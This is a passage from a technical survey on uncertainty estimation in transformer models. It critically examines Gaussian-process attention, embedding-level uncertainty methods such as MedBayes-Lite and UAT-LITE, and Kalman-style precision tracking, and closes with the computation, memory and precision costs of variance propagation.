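The bigger question is whether the spread measures epistemic uncertainty. In the two-key example with equal scores, κ = 1 makes the attention weight uniform between 0 and 1, so the output variance is 0.33. With κ = 10 it is 0.008. If κ is a constant that the researcher picks, as in the standard form of the Weibull version, these variances are the same whether a sentence is unlike anything in the training data or appeared there a thousand times. The scores can still vary with the input, and so change how much the noise affects the output, but the noise itself doesn't shrink as data accumulate. It is therefore as loosely related to the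 posterior over the weights as dropout with a fixed deletion rate is. The reported gains show that this kind of noise can help training, but they are weaker evidence that it measures epistemic uncertainty.

### Attention as a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel, K(x, x′), specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. Once some values are known, the process gives a mean and a variance for the value at any other input, and the variance is larger for inputs far from those with known values.

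Chen and Li (2023), in *Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes*, build on a similarity between attention and the prediction of a sparse Gaussian process, which summarises its training data by a small set of reference points. If a kernel replaces softmax, the attention output at query q is Σⱼ K(q, kⱼ) vⱼ. The mean of a sparse Gaussian process has the same form, with queries as the new inputs and keys as the reference points. The standard formulas for Gaussian processes can therefore supply a variance for the attention output.

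The simplest case has a single reference key at distance r from the query, with a value that is known exactly. For the kernel exp(−r²/2), the variance of the output is

1 − exp(−r²)

This is 0 when the query coincides with the key, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and almost 1 at a distance of 3. Chen and Li use this type of distance-based kernel for images, and an exponential kernel that is closer to ordinary attention for text. A similar calculation for the exponential kernel gives the same kind of dependence on distance, multiplied by a factor that grows with the length of the query vector.

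The direct version of Chen and Li's method is too slow for long inputs. The keys change with every text, so the variance calculation has to invert a new matrix each time, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of tokens. Chen and Li instead compute the variance from a second set of keys, learned in training and shared by all inputs, so the inversion happens once rather than once per text. They found that the number of shared keys could be as small as the average text length divided by the number of heads, or about 100 for texts of 1,000 tokens and ten heads. The time per head still grows with the number of shared keys times the square of the text length, while in ordinary attention it grows only with the square of the text length.

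The kernel must be symmetric, which restricts the model more than the computation does. Queries and keys must come from the same matrix, so the score between "she" and "nurse" is the same in both directions. The kernel values also don't add up to one as softmax weights do. Existing language models meet neither condition, and Chen and Li trained all their models from scratch. They pass uncertainty from one layer to the next by drawing samples, so the predictions still require Monte Carlo averaging.

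The experiments used small transformers on two sets of labelled images, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and sentences to judge as grammatical or not. Accuracy was competitive with that of other transformers, while calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs improved noticeably. The results also depended heavily on the task. A Laplace approximation of the last layer had the best calibration of all the methods on the grammar task, but was worse than ordinary training on the film reviews.

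The variance in this method measures how far a query lies from the shared keys. The method treats the matrices that produce the queries and keys as kernel settings and trains a single value for each, so it doesn't represent uncertainty about them. In the pronoun example, it might give a small variance because the query is of a familiar kind, even though other plausible matrices would send the attention to the other noun. The method is closer to the activation-based approach of Bergna and colleagues than to a posterior over weights.

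Later work has mostly tried to remove the symmetry requirement. In 2024, Yingyi Chen and colleagues built a pair of Gaussian processes from the singular vectors of the attention matrix. This allows separate query and key matrices and replaces the computationally demanding inversion with that of a diagonal matrix. In 2025, Bui and colleagues modelled attention as the covariance between two correlated Gaussian processes, one for the queries and one for the keys, and reported better results than earlier Gaussian-process transformers. Both methods bring the attention pattern closer to that of a standard transformer. But the variance still comes from parameters that must be learned with the network, so a pretrained language model would need substantial further training before it could use either method.

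## Can uncertainty start at the embeddings and steer attention?

One can attach an uncertainty to each token at the start and use it to adjust the attention calculation, instead of deriving uncertain attention from uncertain weights. The uncertainty enters the attention formula as an ordinary number, so there is no need to pass a distribution through softmax. How well this works depends on whether the number is large for tokens the model has learned poorly and small for the rest.

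### What it means for an embedding to be uncertain

A model looks up the same stored vector every time a token appears, so the lookup itself involves no uncertainty. But the entries of the vector are weights, and like all weights they have a posterior. Training adjusts a token's vector mainly when the token occurs, so a rare token's vector rests on much less evidence than a common one's. In the Gaussian approximation, if a token occurred n times and each occurrence adds curvature c, the posterior variance of an entry is roughly

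σ² = 1 / (nc + 1/σ₀²)

where σ₀² is the prior variance. If c and σ₀² are both 1, the variance is 0.09 after ten occurrences and 0.001 after a thousand.

Storing these variances would take little memory. The embedding table of Llama-2-7B has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or 131 million weights, which is about 2% of the model. But the variances don't cover uncertainty about the other 98%. The tokens in "The capital of Australia is" are all common, so their embeddings have almost no posterior variance. If the model doesn't know the answer, the gap is in the later layers, and uncertainty about the embeddings can't reveal it.

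A word with several senses, such as "bank", is a different case. It has one stored vector for both the river and the financial sense, and later layers use the context to determine which applies. More training text makes this vector more precise without removing the ambiguity. If the context leaves both senses open, the uncertainty about the next word is aleatoric.

### Words as Gaussian distributions

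In 2014, before transformers existed, Vilnis and McCallum represented each word by a Gaussian distribution instead of a point. Each word had a learned mean vector μ and a learned covariance Σ. One of their measures of similarity was the overlap between two Gaussians:

∫ N(x; μᵢ, Σᵢ) N(x; μⱼ, Σⱼ) dx = N(μᵢ − μⱼ; 0, Σᵢ + Σⱼ)

Training made this larger for words that occur near each other than for randomly chosen pairs. Their other measure was the KL divergence, which depends on the order of the two words. Suppose that, in one dimension, "animal" has mean 0 and variance 4, and "dog" has mean 1 and variance 0.25. The divergence of "dog" from "animal" is 1.0, while that of "animal" from "dog" is 8.1. The first is smaller because the narrow distribution for "dog" fits inside the wide one for "animal", which matches the fact that every dog is an animal.

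Words with broad meanings tended to get large variances. These variances describe the range of a word's uses, not the model's uncertainty about it. "Animal" would keep its wide Gaussian after any amount of training text, whereas a posterior variance would shrink as the text grew. In 2017, Athiwaratkun and Wilson gave each word several Gaussians, so that "bank" could have a separate peak for each sense, but these also describe meaning rather than uncertainty.

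Current language models store only a single vector for each token. *MedBayes-Lite* and *UAT-LITE*, both from Hossain's team, apply Monte Carlo dropout to the embeddings to get a spread of vectors without retraining.

### What dropout on an embedding measures

Dropout with rate p replaces an entry z with 0 with probability p, and with z/(1 − p) otherwise. The rescaling keeps the average at z. The variance is the average square minus the squared average:

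Var = (1 − p) · z²/(1 − p)² − z² = z² · p/(1 − p)

The standard deviation is therefore |z| √(p/(1 − p)), which is a third of |z| when p is 0.1. An entry of 0.6 then has a standard deviation of 0.2, whether its token occurred ten times in training or ten million times.

How often a token occurs can affect its uncertainty under dropout only indirectly, if rare tokens have unusually long or short vectors. If their vectors are short, dropout makes rare tokens look more certain than common ones, when they should look less certain.

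BERT, an encoder model that both papers use, mostly removes even the differences in length between embeddings, because it normalises each one before applying dropout. Apart from a learned scale and shift, every normalised vector has an average squared entry of 1, so its average dropout variance is p/(1 − p) for every token. With p = 0.1, that is about 0.11 for both "the" and the name of a rare disease.

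### MedBayes-Lite

Hossain and colleagues designed *MedBayes-Lite* to carry uncertainty through a clinical language model in three stages, without retraining. The first stage runs the model several times with dropout and records the mean and variance of each token's embedding. The second reduces the attention weight αᵢⱼ on tokens with a high uncertainty U:

α̃ᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ exp(−λU(xⱼ)) / Σₖ αᵢₖ exp(−λU(xₖ))

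Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example, the attention weights for "is" were 0.88 on "Australia" and 0.12 on "capital". If the penalty factor were 0.5 for "Australia" and 1 for "capital", the weights would become 0.79 and 0.21. If both tokens had the same uncertainty, the factors would cancel and the weights would stay the same. Since normalised embeddings have nearly equal dropout variances, this stage may have very little effect in a BERT-type model.

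The third stage decides whether to answer. It computes a confidence from the entropy H(p) of the predicted probabilities over K options,

C = 1 − H(p) / log K

and passes the question to a clinician if C is below a threshold. With four options and a threshold of 0.7, the top answer needs a probability of just over 0.9 if the others share the rest equally.

The original paper, from November 2025, reports that the method reduced overconfidence by 32–48% on medical questions and patient records, and that in simulations it could prevent up to 41% of diagnostic errors by flagging uncertain predictions. Some of its other claims don't hold up. It reports that the method adds less than 10% to running time, but in its own measurements the time rises from 32 to 60 milliseconds with ten samples, an increase of 88%. It also gives results for GPT-4-type models, but outsiders can reach those models only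 through an interface that returns text and sometimes probabilities, so they can't switch on dropout inside them or change their attention weights.

Hossain and colleagues later rewrote the paper and withdrew much of this. In the new version, they set λ to zero in every experiment, which turns off the attention stage, and they describe that stage only in an appendix. They also say that they ran no GPT-class models and that ten samples roughly double the running time. The remaining method consists of Monte Carlo dropout, temperature scaling and a confidence threshold. The table gives their results at a threshold of 0.7 for PubMedBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, on questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

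| Method | ECE | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Area under the risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.255 | 54.1% | 57.1% | 0.376 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.081 | 21.7% | 72.1% | 0.375 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.087 | 20.0% | 72.3% | 0.392 |
| MedBayes-Lite | 0.023 | 10.0% | 81.8% | 0.392 |

MedBayes-Lite is much better calibrated than the ordinary model, and it is right more often when it answers. But it answers only a tenth of the questions, and the area under its risk-coverage curve is slightly worse. The extra accuracy comes from answering fewer questions, not from ranking answers better. Hossain and colleagues draw the same conclusion. On a separate set of questions about research abstracts, they found that ensembles ranked answers best.

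Their test of different dropout rates shows that a lower calibration error doesn't always mean a better model. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the ECE from 0.156 to 0.010, but it also cut accuracy from 47% to 33%, and no prediction reached the threshold of 0.7.

The system also missed some errors that matter in medicine. Adding irrelevant material to a question lowered average confidence by 0.051, but corrupting its numbers or vital signs changed confidence by only 0.001. Uncertainty about individual embeddings would probably not help, because a dangerous dose can be written with the same familiar digits as a safe one.

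### Splitting the variance between layers

The original *MedBayes-Lite* also announced a theorem that divides a prediction's variance among the layers, which the team called the first of its kind for transformers. Such a division has to follow from the law of total variance. Let ŷ be the output and h an intermediate result, and let m(h) be the average output given h. Then

ŷ − E[ŷ] = (ŷ − m(h)) + (m(h) − E[ŷ])

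Squaring both sides and averaging removes the cross term, because ŷ − m(h) averages to zero for every h. This leaves

Var[ŷ] = E[Var(ŷ | h)] + Var(E[ŷ | h])

*MedBayes-Lite* labels the first term aleatoric and the second epistemic. These labels would be correct if h contained all the uncertain weights. If h is an embedding, the first term also includes the effect of every uncertain weight in the layers above it. Suppose embeddings contribute a variance of 1, later weights contribute 2, and the outcome has an irreducible variance of 1. The formula gives an epistemic part of 1 and an aleatoric part of 3, but the epistemic part should be 3 and the aleatoric part 1.

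To split the variance between L layers, let hₗ stand for all the tokens' vectors after layer l, and mₗ for the average output given hₗ. The starting vectors h₀ are known, and after the last layer m_L is the output itself. The output's deviation from its average is then a sum of steps, mₗ − mₗ₋₁, one for each layer. Each step averages to zero given everything before it, so the cross terms vanish again:

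Var[ŷ] = Σₗ E[Var(mₗ | hₗ₋₁)]

In *UAT-LITE*, Hossain and colleagues define the contribution of layer l as

Vₗ = E[Var(ŷ | hₗ₋₁)]

where the variance is over the dropout noise in layer l. This has ŷ where the correct formula has mₗ. If one first averages out the noise of all later layers, the two agree. Taken literally, however, ŷ still contains that later noise, so the formula counts it again at every layer. With three layers that each add independent noise of variance 1, the literal contributions are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6 instead of 3.

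In *UAT-LITE*, hₗ is the vector of a single summary token, so the definition also omits the uncertainty in the other tokens that later layers read.

The published example gives little reason to think the decomposition is informative. It compares two questions, only one of which can be answered from the passage. Each of the first four layers contributed 5.4% of the variance for both questions. Each of the next four contributed 8.7% for the answerable question and 8.8% for the unanswerable one, and each of the three after that contributed 12.6% and 12.5%, respectively. Hossain and colleagues interpret the late layers as "confident reasoning" in one case and unresolved ambiguity in the other, but the numbers are almost identical. They describe the decomposition as a diagnostic based on a standard identity, not a new result, and the rewritten *MedBayes-Lite* no longer uses a closed-form version.

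### UAT-LITE changes the scores

*UAT-LITE* does steer attention in its experiments. For each token, Hossain and colleagues take the standard deviation of every embedding entry across the dropout passes, and average these to get the token's uncertainty U. They then multiply the attention scores by a factor that falls as uncertainty rises:

ãᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ exp(−λuᵢⱼ)

Each pass uses U as estimated from the passes before it. Measuring spread takes samples from at least two earlier passes, so steering starts at the third pass.

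The effect depends on whose uncertainty goes into uᵢⱼ. By default, it is the uncertainty of token i, which supplies the query. All of that token's scores then shrink by the same factor, which is equivalent to raising the temperature of its softmax. If the token "is" has scores of 2 and 0 and the factor is 0.5, the scores become 1 and 0, and the attention weights go from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.73 and 0.27. An uncertain token therefore spreads its own attention more evenly, but other tokens attend to it as much as before. This doesn't match the paper's description of the method as reducing the influence of unstable tokens.

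Using the uncertainty of token j, the one receiving attention, comes closer to that description, but it is also flawed because the penalty can increase an uncertain token's influence. Multiplying a negative score by a factor below 1 moves it towards zero. If two tokens have scores of 0 and −2, the second gets 0.12 of the attention. A penalty factor of 0.5 on the second changes its score to −1 and raises its share to 0.27.

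Whether a score is negative is also partly arbitrary. Adding the same constant to all of a query's scores has no effect on ordinary attention, so training doesn't determine that constant. If the scores in the example were 3 and 1 instead of 0 and −2, ordinary attention would be the same, but the penalty would lower the second token's share to 0.08. The formula in *MedBayes-Lite* avoids this problem by multiplying the attention weights, which are always positive. This is equivalent to subtracting λU from the score.

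Penalising the receiving token gave the lowest calibration error on two of three tasks but sharply reduced accuracy on the third. Hossain and colleagues chose the querying token as the default because it balanced calibration and accuracy best.

The main experiments used BERT-base, with 110 million weights. The tasks were to judge whether a passage answers a question (SQuAD 2.0), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). The table gives the ECE, averaged over five random seeds. All five runs use the same trained model, so the seeds vary the dropout noise but not the training.

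| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| Dropout at UAT-LITE's rates, no steering | 0.186 | 0.109 | 0.054 | 0.116 |
| Global dropout, ten passes | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.089 |
| UAT-LITE, ten passes | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.096 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

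UAT-LITE lowered the ECE on MNLI by 22%, from 0.0816 to 0.0638, but raised it on SST-2. The average ECE fell by 10%, although the abstract reports a reduction of about 20%. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that temperature scaling alone did far better. Adding UAT-LITE to temperature scaling helped only on SQuAD 2.0.

The UAT-LITE paper credits the attention step for the gain because dropout at the same rates without steering did worse on average. But global dropout with ten passes, which leaves the attention formula alone, beat UAT-LITE on all three tasks. The two dropout baselines differ from each other by more than UAT-LITE differs from either, so the choice of dropout settings could account for the whole effect. The strength of the penalty also made little difference. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 changed the ECE on SQuAD 2.0 from 0.065 to 0.064 with ten passes.

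UAT-LITE didn't improve the ranking of answers either. On MNLI, the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.145 for ordinary BERT and 0.148 for UAT-LITE. Across six datasets, four of them chosen to differ from the training data, UAT-LITE's area was lower than ordinary BERT's on one, the same on one and higher on four.

The most striking gain was on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. On one type of pair, accuracy rose from 34% to 56% when the second sentence didn't follow from the first. But overall accuracy on that type rose by less than a percentage point, so the model must have lost nearly as much accuracy on the pairs where the second sentence did follow. It apparently answered "doesn't follow" more often without getting better at telling the cases apart. In BERT-large, the largest model tested, UAT-LITE raised the calibration error by 13%.

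### Does the token uncertainty carry information?

Hossain and colleagues ran several checks on whether their token uncertainty, U, might only reflect the length of the embedding vector. They found almost no correlation between the two (−0.007 on MNLI and −0.026 on SQuAD). This doesn't contradict the dropout derivation. If normalisation gives all the vectors nearly the same length, length can't explain much of the variation in U.

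They also multiplied the embeddings by 0.5, 2 or 4 and checked whether the same tokens remained the most uncertain. By the derivation, this should multiply all the standard deviations by the same constant and leave their order unchanged. The rank correlation between the old and new uncertainties was only 0.10 to 0.23. Tokens may barely differ in their true dropout spread, with the order depending mostly on which entries the random masks deleted. If so, a correlation of 0.23 would mean that over three quarters of the variation in U is sampling noise. Rescaling may also have changed the order by altering the balance between word and position information before normalisation.

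The best evidence for U is its rank correlation of 0.41 on MNLI with the mutual information of the final prediction, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. On SQuAD the correlation was 0.17. However, U and the mutual information come from the same dropout passes, so the correlation doesn't show that either reflects gaps in the training data. Comparing U with how often each token occurred in training would test this more directly.

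Another check casts doubt on whether U influences the predictions at all. Hossain and colleagues replaced the average standard deviation with three other measures of spread. Two of them gave the same accuracy, ECE and log-likelihood as the original to four decimal places on both datasets. One of those two was a total variance, which is on a different scale and should have produced a different penalty. The identical results suggest that the penalty hardly matters, although the team interprets them as a sign of robustness.

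### A precision for every token

Both methods compute a token's uncertainty once, at the embedding, and reuse it in every layer. *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise* (Long, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead updates it as the token moves through the network. Its Bayesian Filtering Transformer gives every entry of every token's vector a precision λ, which is one divided by the variance.

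The idea comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements. Suppose one thermometer reads 20 degrees and another reads 22, with independent errors and a precision of 1 each. The filter starts at 20 and moves a fraction K of the way to 22, where K is the new reading's share of the total precision. That gives 21 degrees with a precision of 2. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) also builds a language-modelling architecture on the principle of giving more reliable observations more influence.

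In Long and colleagues' version, attention supplies the new measurement. They multiply each attention weight by the average precision λ̄ⱼ of the token it refers to and rescale:

α̃ₜⱼ = αₜⱼ λ̄ⱼ / Σₘ αₜₘ λ̄ₘ

This is the same as adding log λ̄ⱼ to the score, so unlike *UAT-LITE*'s rule it always lowers the share of a less precise token relative to the others. The attention output is eₜ = Σⱼ α̃ₜⱼ vⱼ, and its variance comes from how much the values disagree:

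Var(eₜ) = ( Σⱼ α̃ₜⱼ (vⱼ − eₜ)² + 1/d ) / (nₜ + 1), with nₜ = 1 / Σⱼ α̃ₜⱼ²

Here nₜ is the effective number of tokens attended to, and d is the length of the key vectors. The 1/d and the 1 act as a weak prior that keeps the variance above zero. At the residual connection, the model adds only part of the attention output:

Kₜ = λₜᵒᵇˢ / (λₜ + λₜᵒᵇˢ), h′ₜ = hₜ + Kₜ eₜ, λ′ₜ = λₜ + λₜᵒᵇˢ

where λₜᵒᵇˢ = 1/Var(eₜ). The feed-forward step then changes the precision to

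λ″ₜ = 1 / ( (1 + J)²/λ′ₜ + Q )

where J is the slope of each feed-forward output with respect to the matching input, and Q is learned noise. Without Q, precision would build up from layer to layer until K approached zero and the model ignored attention.

The feed-forward rule is better than the independence rule that Streamlining and CVP use at residual connections, because its factor (1 + J)² accounts for the dependence between the branch and its input, but it still ignores correlations between entries.

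The attention variance is harder to justify as epistemic uncertainty. In the earlier example, "she" attends equally to "nurse" and "doctor", which have values of +1 and −1. With d = 64, the formula gives a variance of 0.34, close to the 0.39 that came from uncertain scores. But it would give 0.34 even if the scores were known exactly, because it measures how much the words' values differ, not how much the result varies across plausible sets of weights. If all the attention went to "nurse", the variance would be 0.008, however uncertain that choice was.

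The Kalman step also assumes that attention provides an independent measurement of the same quantity. In the thermometer example, the filter adds K times the difference between the readings. Long and colleagues add K times eₜ, which they describe both as an estimate of the token's state and as the correction to it. If eₜ were an estimate of 22, their formula would turn 20 into 31. A network could learn to output corrections, but the training objective doesn't require it. The errors also aren't independent, because the same weight matrices produce every token's vector.

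*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) similarly notes that the weighted average of values in ordinary attention resembles a Bayesian average over hypotheses, but that this alone doesn't make the attention weights posterior probabilities.

There is good evidence that the design improves predictions. Long and colleagues tested it mainly in recommendation systems, which predict the next item a user will choose much as a language model predicts the next token. They added it to three existing systems and ran each on six datasets with 20 random seeds. The right item was among the top ten predictions more often in 17 of the 18 comparisons, with relative changes ranging from −0.4% to +15.1%. On a dataset of sports products, the gain was 14.5% for the rarest fifth of items and 0.4% for the most popular fifth.

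They also fine-tuned TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, on deliberately noisy data. When they corrupted up to 40% of the answer tokens in the training set, the method raised the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, by an average of 3.9% in relative terms. When they added irrelevant passages to the prompt, the average gain was 7.8%.

The language results don't clearly support Long and colleagues' claim that tracking precision helps most where the signal is weakest. The gain was 8.3% on uncorrupted data, more than the average across all noise levels. It was 10.3% with five passages in the prompt and only 4.5% with twenty. Part of the benefit may come from letting the model scale down its attention output. Qiu and colleagues found in 2025 that a learned gate on that output improves language models without tracking precision.

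These are all measures of accuracy, so they don't show whether the precisions identify predictions that are likely to be wrong, and the precisions themselves suggest that they don't. Long and colleagues started rare items with a lower precision than popular ones because the model had seen less of them. Training reversed the order, and in the second layer rare items had a precision of about 16 and popular items about 10. They explain that this makes the model rely less on noisy context when it handles rare items, which may well be why its recommendations improve. But a posterior would be wider for rare items, not narrower. A system that used these precisions to decide when to abstain would trust the model most where it had the least data.

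## How much computation and memory does propagation need?

Variance propagation that keeps one variance per value and ignores all correlations takes two to three times as long as an ordinary run and uses roughly twice the memory. These measurements come from models with fewer than 230 million weights. Large language models add further obstacles because they use specialised attention code and often store their weights at low precision.

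### The size of a covariance

The table lists the memory for the token vectors at one point in the network. The figures are for a text of 8,192 tokens and a model whose token vectors have 4,096 entries, at two bytes per number.

| What the model keeps | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One value per entry | 34 million | 67 MB |
| A mean and a variance per entry | 67 million | 134 MB |
| A full covariance for each token | 137 billion | 275 GB |
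| A joint covariance over all tokens | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 2 million GB |

Covariance matrices are symmetric, so the last two figures could be halved. The model can also discard one layer's covariances once it has computed the next layer's. Even so, storing full covariances for all the tokens would take 137 GB, more than the 80 GB on each of the A100 and H100 chips used for the timings below.

Propagating a full covariance also takes more computation. Multiplying one token's vector by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W takes 16.8 million multiplications. Propagating the vector's full covariance Σ through W, which gives WΣWᵀ, takes 137 billion, or 8,192 times as many, even if W is known exactly. This is why nearly every method for transformers uses a diagonal covariance.

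### Running time

The rule for linear layers explains most of the extra time. Grouping its terms gives

Var[y] = Σⱼ (E[wⱼ]² + Var[wⱼ]) Var[xⱼ] + Σⱼ Var[wⱼ] E[xⱼ]² + Var[b]

Each of the two sums takes one matrix product and the mean takes another, so a layer with uncertain weights needs three products instead of one. If the weights are known, the second sum is zero, so the layer needs only two.

Wieczorek and colleagues measured times close to this on A100 chips. Across models of 1.8 to 228 million weights, Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP) took 2.2 to 2.9 times as long as one sampled pass, and Streamlining took 2.0 to 2.6 times as long. They compiled the code for every method, including sampling, so the comparison is fair. CVP therefore took 28% to 45% less time than four sampled passes would.

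Li and colleagues reported a much smaller overhead for Streamlining. On an H100, their vision transformer of about 86 million weights took 3.7 milliseconds for an ordinary pass and 4.4 with propagation. But in their tests with this model, they made only the last two of its twelve blocks uncertain. If propagation doubles the time in those two blocks, the total rises by about 17%, close to the 19% they measured.

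How much propagation saves over sampling depends on how many samples are needed. With the same vision transformer, Li and colleagues found that results stopped improving at about 50 samples, while small regression networks needed about 1,000. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (Klein, Selker and colleagues, 2025) found that estimates of aleatoric uncertainty were stable with few samples, but those of epistemic uncertainty needed more, especially on unfamiliar images.

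Klein and colleagues also wrote dedicated propagation code for ARM processors in embedded devices. On small batches, it ran up to 3,900 times as fast as sampling. Much of that gain probably came from the compiled code, since skipping repeated passes could explain a factor that large only if the baseline drew thousands of samples. Their library supports simple feed-forward and convolutional networks, but not transformers.

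An ensemble needs a forward pass and a full copy of the weights for each member. On a small image classifier with 200 hidden units per layer, Bergna and colleagues measured test times of 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network, 4.3 for Monte Carlo dropout and 11.9 for an ensemble. Their activation-based method took 2.1 seconds. Its overhead was larger on a deeper convolutional network, where it took 2.9 seconds and the ordinary network took 0.8.

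Bayesian adapters solve the memory problem, but sampling from them is still slow. The variances for the 4.48 million weights in the Llama-2-7B adapter described earlier take only 9 MB. However, each draw of the adapter's weights changes the activations from the first adapted layer onwards, so the model has to run again from there. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) shortens one step by calculating the mean and variance of an adapter's output directly. It then draws a random output from them, so the later layers still receive a sample, and measuring the spread of the final predictions still takes repeated runs.

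| Route | Computation | Extra memory with 7 billion weights | Measured example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo sampling, M draws | M passes | 14 GB of variances | 208 ms, against 3.7 ms for one pass (Li and colleagues, H100, 86 million weights) |
| Variance propagation | 2 to 3 passes | 14 GB of variances, and twice the activations | 2.2 to 2.9 passes (Wieczorek and colleagues, A100, 1.8 to 228 million weights) |
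| Ensemble of M models | M passes, after M training runs | 14 GB for each extra model | 11.9 s, against 1.2 s for one network (Bergna and colleagues, small classifier) |
| Bayesian adapter, M draws | up to M passes | 9 MB of variances | 23% more training time for Bayesian-LoRA |
| M sampled answers | one reading of the prompt, then M answers | none for weights | – |

The last row covers output-only methods such as semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers. Because the weights stay fixed, the model processes the prompt once and reuses the result for every answer. With a prompt of 8,192 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, ten answers require processing 9,192 tokens. Ten draws of the weights require about 83,000, because the model must process the prompt again for each draw. Propagation at 2.5 times the normal work for one answer is equivalent to processing about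 21,000 tokens.

With a prompt of 100 tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens each, propagation instead takes less computation than sampling. It is equivalent to processing 2,750 tokens, while ten sampled answers require 10,100. At these settings, propagation takes less computation than ten sampled answers only if the prompt is less than five times as long as the answer.

### Attention code that never stores the attention weights

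For a text of 8,192 tokens, one attention head has 67 million attention weights, and a layer with 32 heads would need 4.3 GB to store them. Large models avoid this with fused kernels, GPU programs that carry out the whole attention step at once. The best known, FlashAttention, works through the keys in blocks, keeping a running maximum and a running sum for each query while it builds up the output (*AVO*, 2026). Memory then grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, according to *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025).

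The fixed-attention rule needs the square of each attention weight, which is awkward because there is no stored table of weights to square. The modified kernel that Bergna and colleagues suggested would solve this, but writing it is specialist work. For example, the latest version of FlashAttention, for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, assigns different jobs to separate groups of threads, such as computing the softmax or rescaling the output.

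There is a slower route that needs no new GPU code. Rux and Neumayer (2026), in *Fast Gauss Sums via Flash Attention*, make use of a by-product of fused kernels, the logarithm of the sum at the bottom of the softmax:

Lᵢ(a) = log Σₘ exp(aᵢₘ)

They use it to compute sums of Gaussian functions, but the same algebra gives squared attention weights:

αᵢⱼ² = softmax(2a)ᵢⱼ · exp( Lᵢ(2a) − 2Lᵢ(a) )

One can therefore call the standard kernel a second time, with doubled scores and with variances in place of values, and multiply each row of the result by the exponential factor. In the earlier example, scores of 2 and 0 gave attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Doubled scores give 0.982 and 0.018. Multiplying these by the factor, 0.790, gives 0.776 and 0.014, the squares of the original weights.

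This calls the attention kernel twice. A purpose-built kernel could compute the scores once and use them for both the means and the variances, so the lack of one makes propagation slower but doesn't prevent it. Rux and Neumayer's sums had a relative error of about 0.0004 at 16-bit precision.

### Memory for past tokens and for weights

A model that generates text keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. With 32 layers of width 4,096, this cache takes 4.3 GB for 8,192 tokens. The fixed-attention rule adds a variance for each value, which brings the cache to 6.4 GB. Letting the attention scores vary as well would also require variances for the keys, bringing the total to 8.6 GB. Many recent models share keys and values between heads, which reduces all these figures in proportion.

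Monte Carlo sampling needs more memory here because each draw uses different weights, which produce different keys and values. Ten draws run in parallel would need ten caches, or 43 GB in total.

Storing variances for the weights takes even more memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB at two bytes per weight, and a variance for every weight takes another 14 GB. With 70 billion weights, the total rises from 140 to 280 GB. This can also slow the model down, because a model generating one token at a time often spends most of its time reading weights from memory, and propagation has to read twice as much.

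Bergna and colleagues' method stores activations from training text rather than weight variances. For Llama-3.2-3B, Bergna and colleagues collected about 12 million activation vectors of 3,072 entries from each chosen layer. At two bytes per entry, that is 74 GB per layer. Compressing the activations to 100,000 representative vectors reduces this to 0.6 GB, but they still call this memory the method's main limitation.

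### When rounding is as large as the uncertainty

Large models often run with weights rounded to 16, 8 or even 4 bits. The table compares typical rounding errors with the standard deviation of a posterior. The 16-bit row is for a weight near 0.02 in the common bfloat16 format. The 8-bit and 4-bit rows are for evenly spaced levels between −0.06 and 0.06.

| Source of variation in a weight | Standard deviation |
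|---|---|
| Rounding to 16 bits | 0.00004 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.00014 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.0023 |
| Posterior at the start of training, in Wieczorek and colleagues' transformers | 0.002 to 0.010 |
| Posterior after a trillion examples | 0.00001 |

The posterior figures come from the IVON optimiser's formula. The last row assumes h + δ = 0.01, as in the earlier example. Rounding to 16 bits does little harm to a posterior as wide as those in Wieczorek and colleagues' experiments. Rounding to 4 bits can shift each weight by about the width of the narrowest of those posteriors. A posterior based on a trillion examples could be narrower than the 16-bit rounding error.

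In a low-precision format, a sampled weight that moves by less than half the gap between adjacent representable values rounds back to its original value, so the samples may not vary. Propagation avoids this by storing the variance separately, but variances are very small. A standard deviation of 0.002 gives a variance of 0.000004, and float16 loses precision below about 0.00006. Storing standard deviations instead would help.

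*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains that some propagation code passes on the average square of each value instead of its variance, which avoids conversions between layers. At low precision, this can lose the variance. For example, a value with mean 3 and variance 0.001 has an average square of 9.001. Near 9, bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the average square rounds to 9, and subtracting the squared mean gives a variance of 0.

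Newer attention kernels round the queries and keys as well. *FLAMIA* (2026) uses an 8-bit format that can change each entry by up to about 6%. These errors partly cancel when the kernel sums the products, but the fixed-attention rule treats the resulting scores as exact.

### Between a diagonal and a full covariance

One compromise keeps covariances only within blocks of entries. With blocks of 64, the covariances in the 8,192-token example take 4.3 GB instead of 275 GB. But the next weight matrix mixes entries from all the blocks, so the method has to discard the new correlations between blocks after every linear layer.

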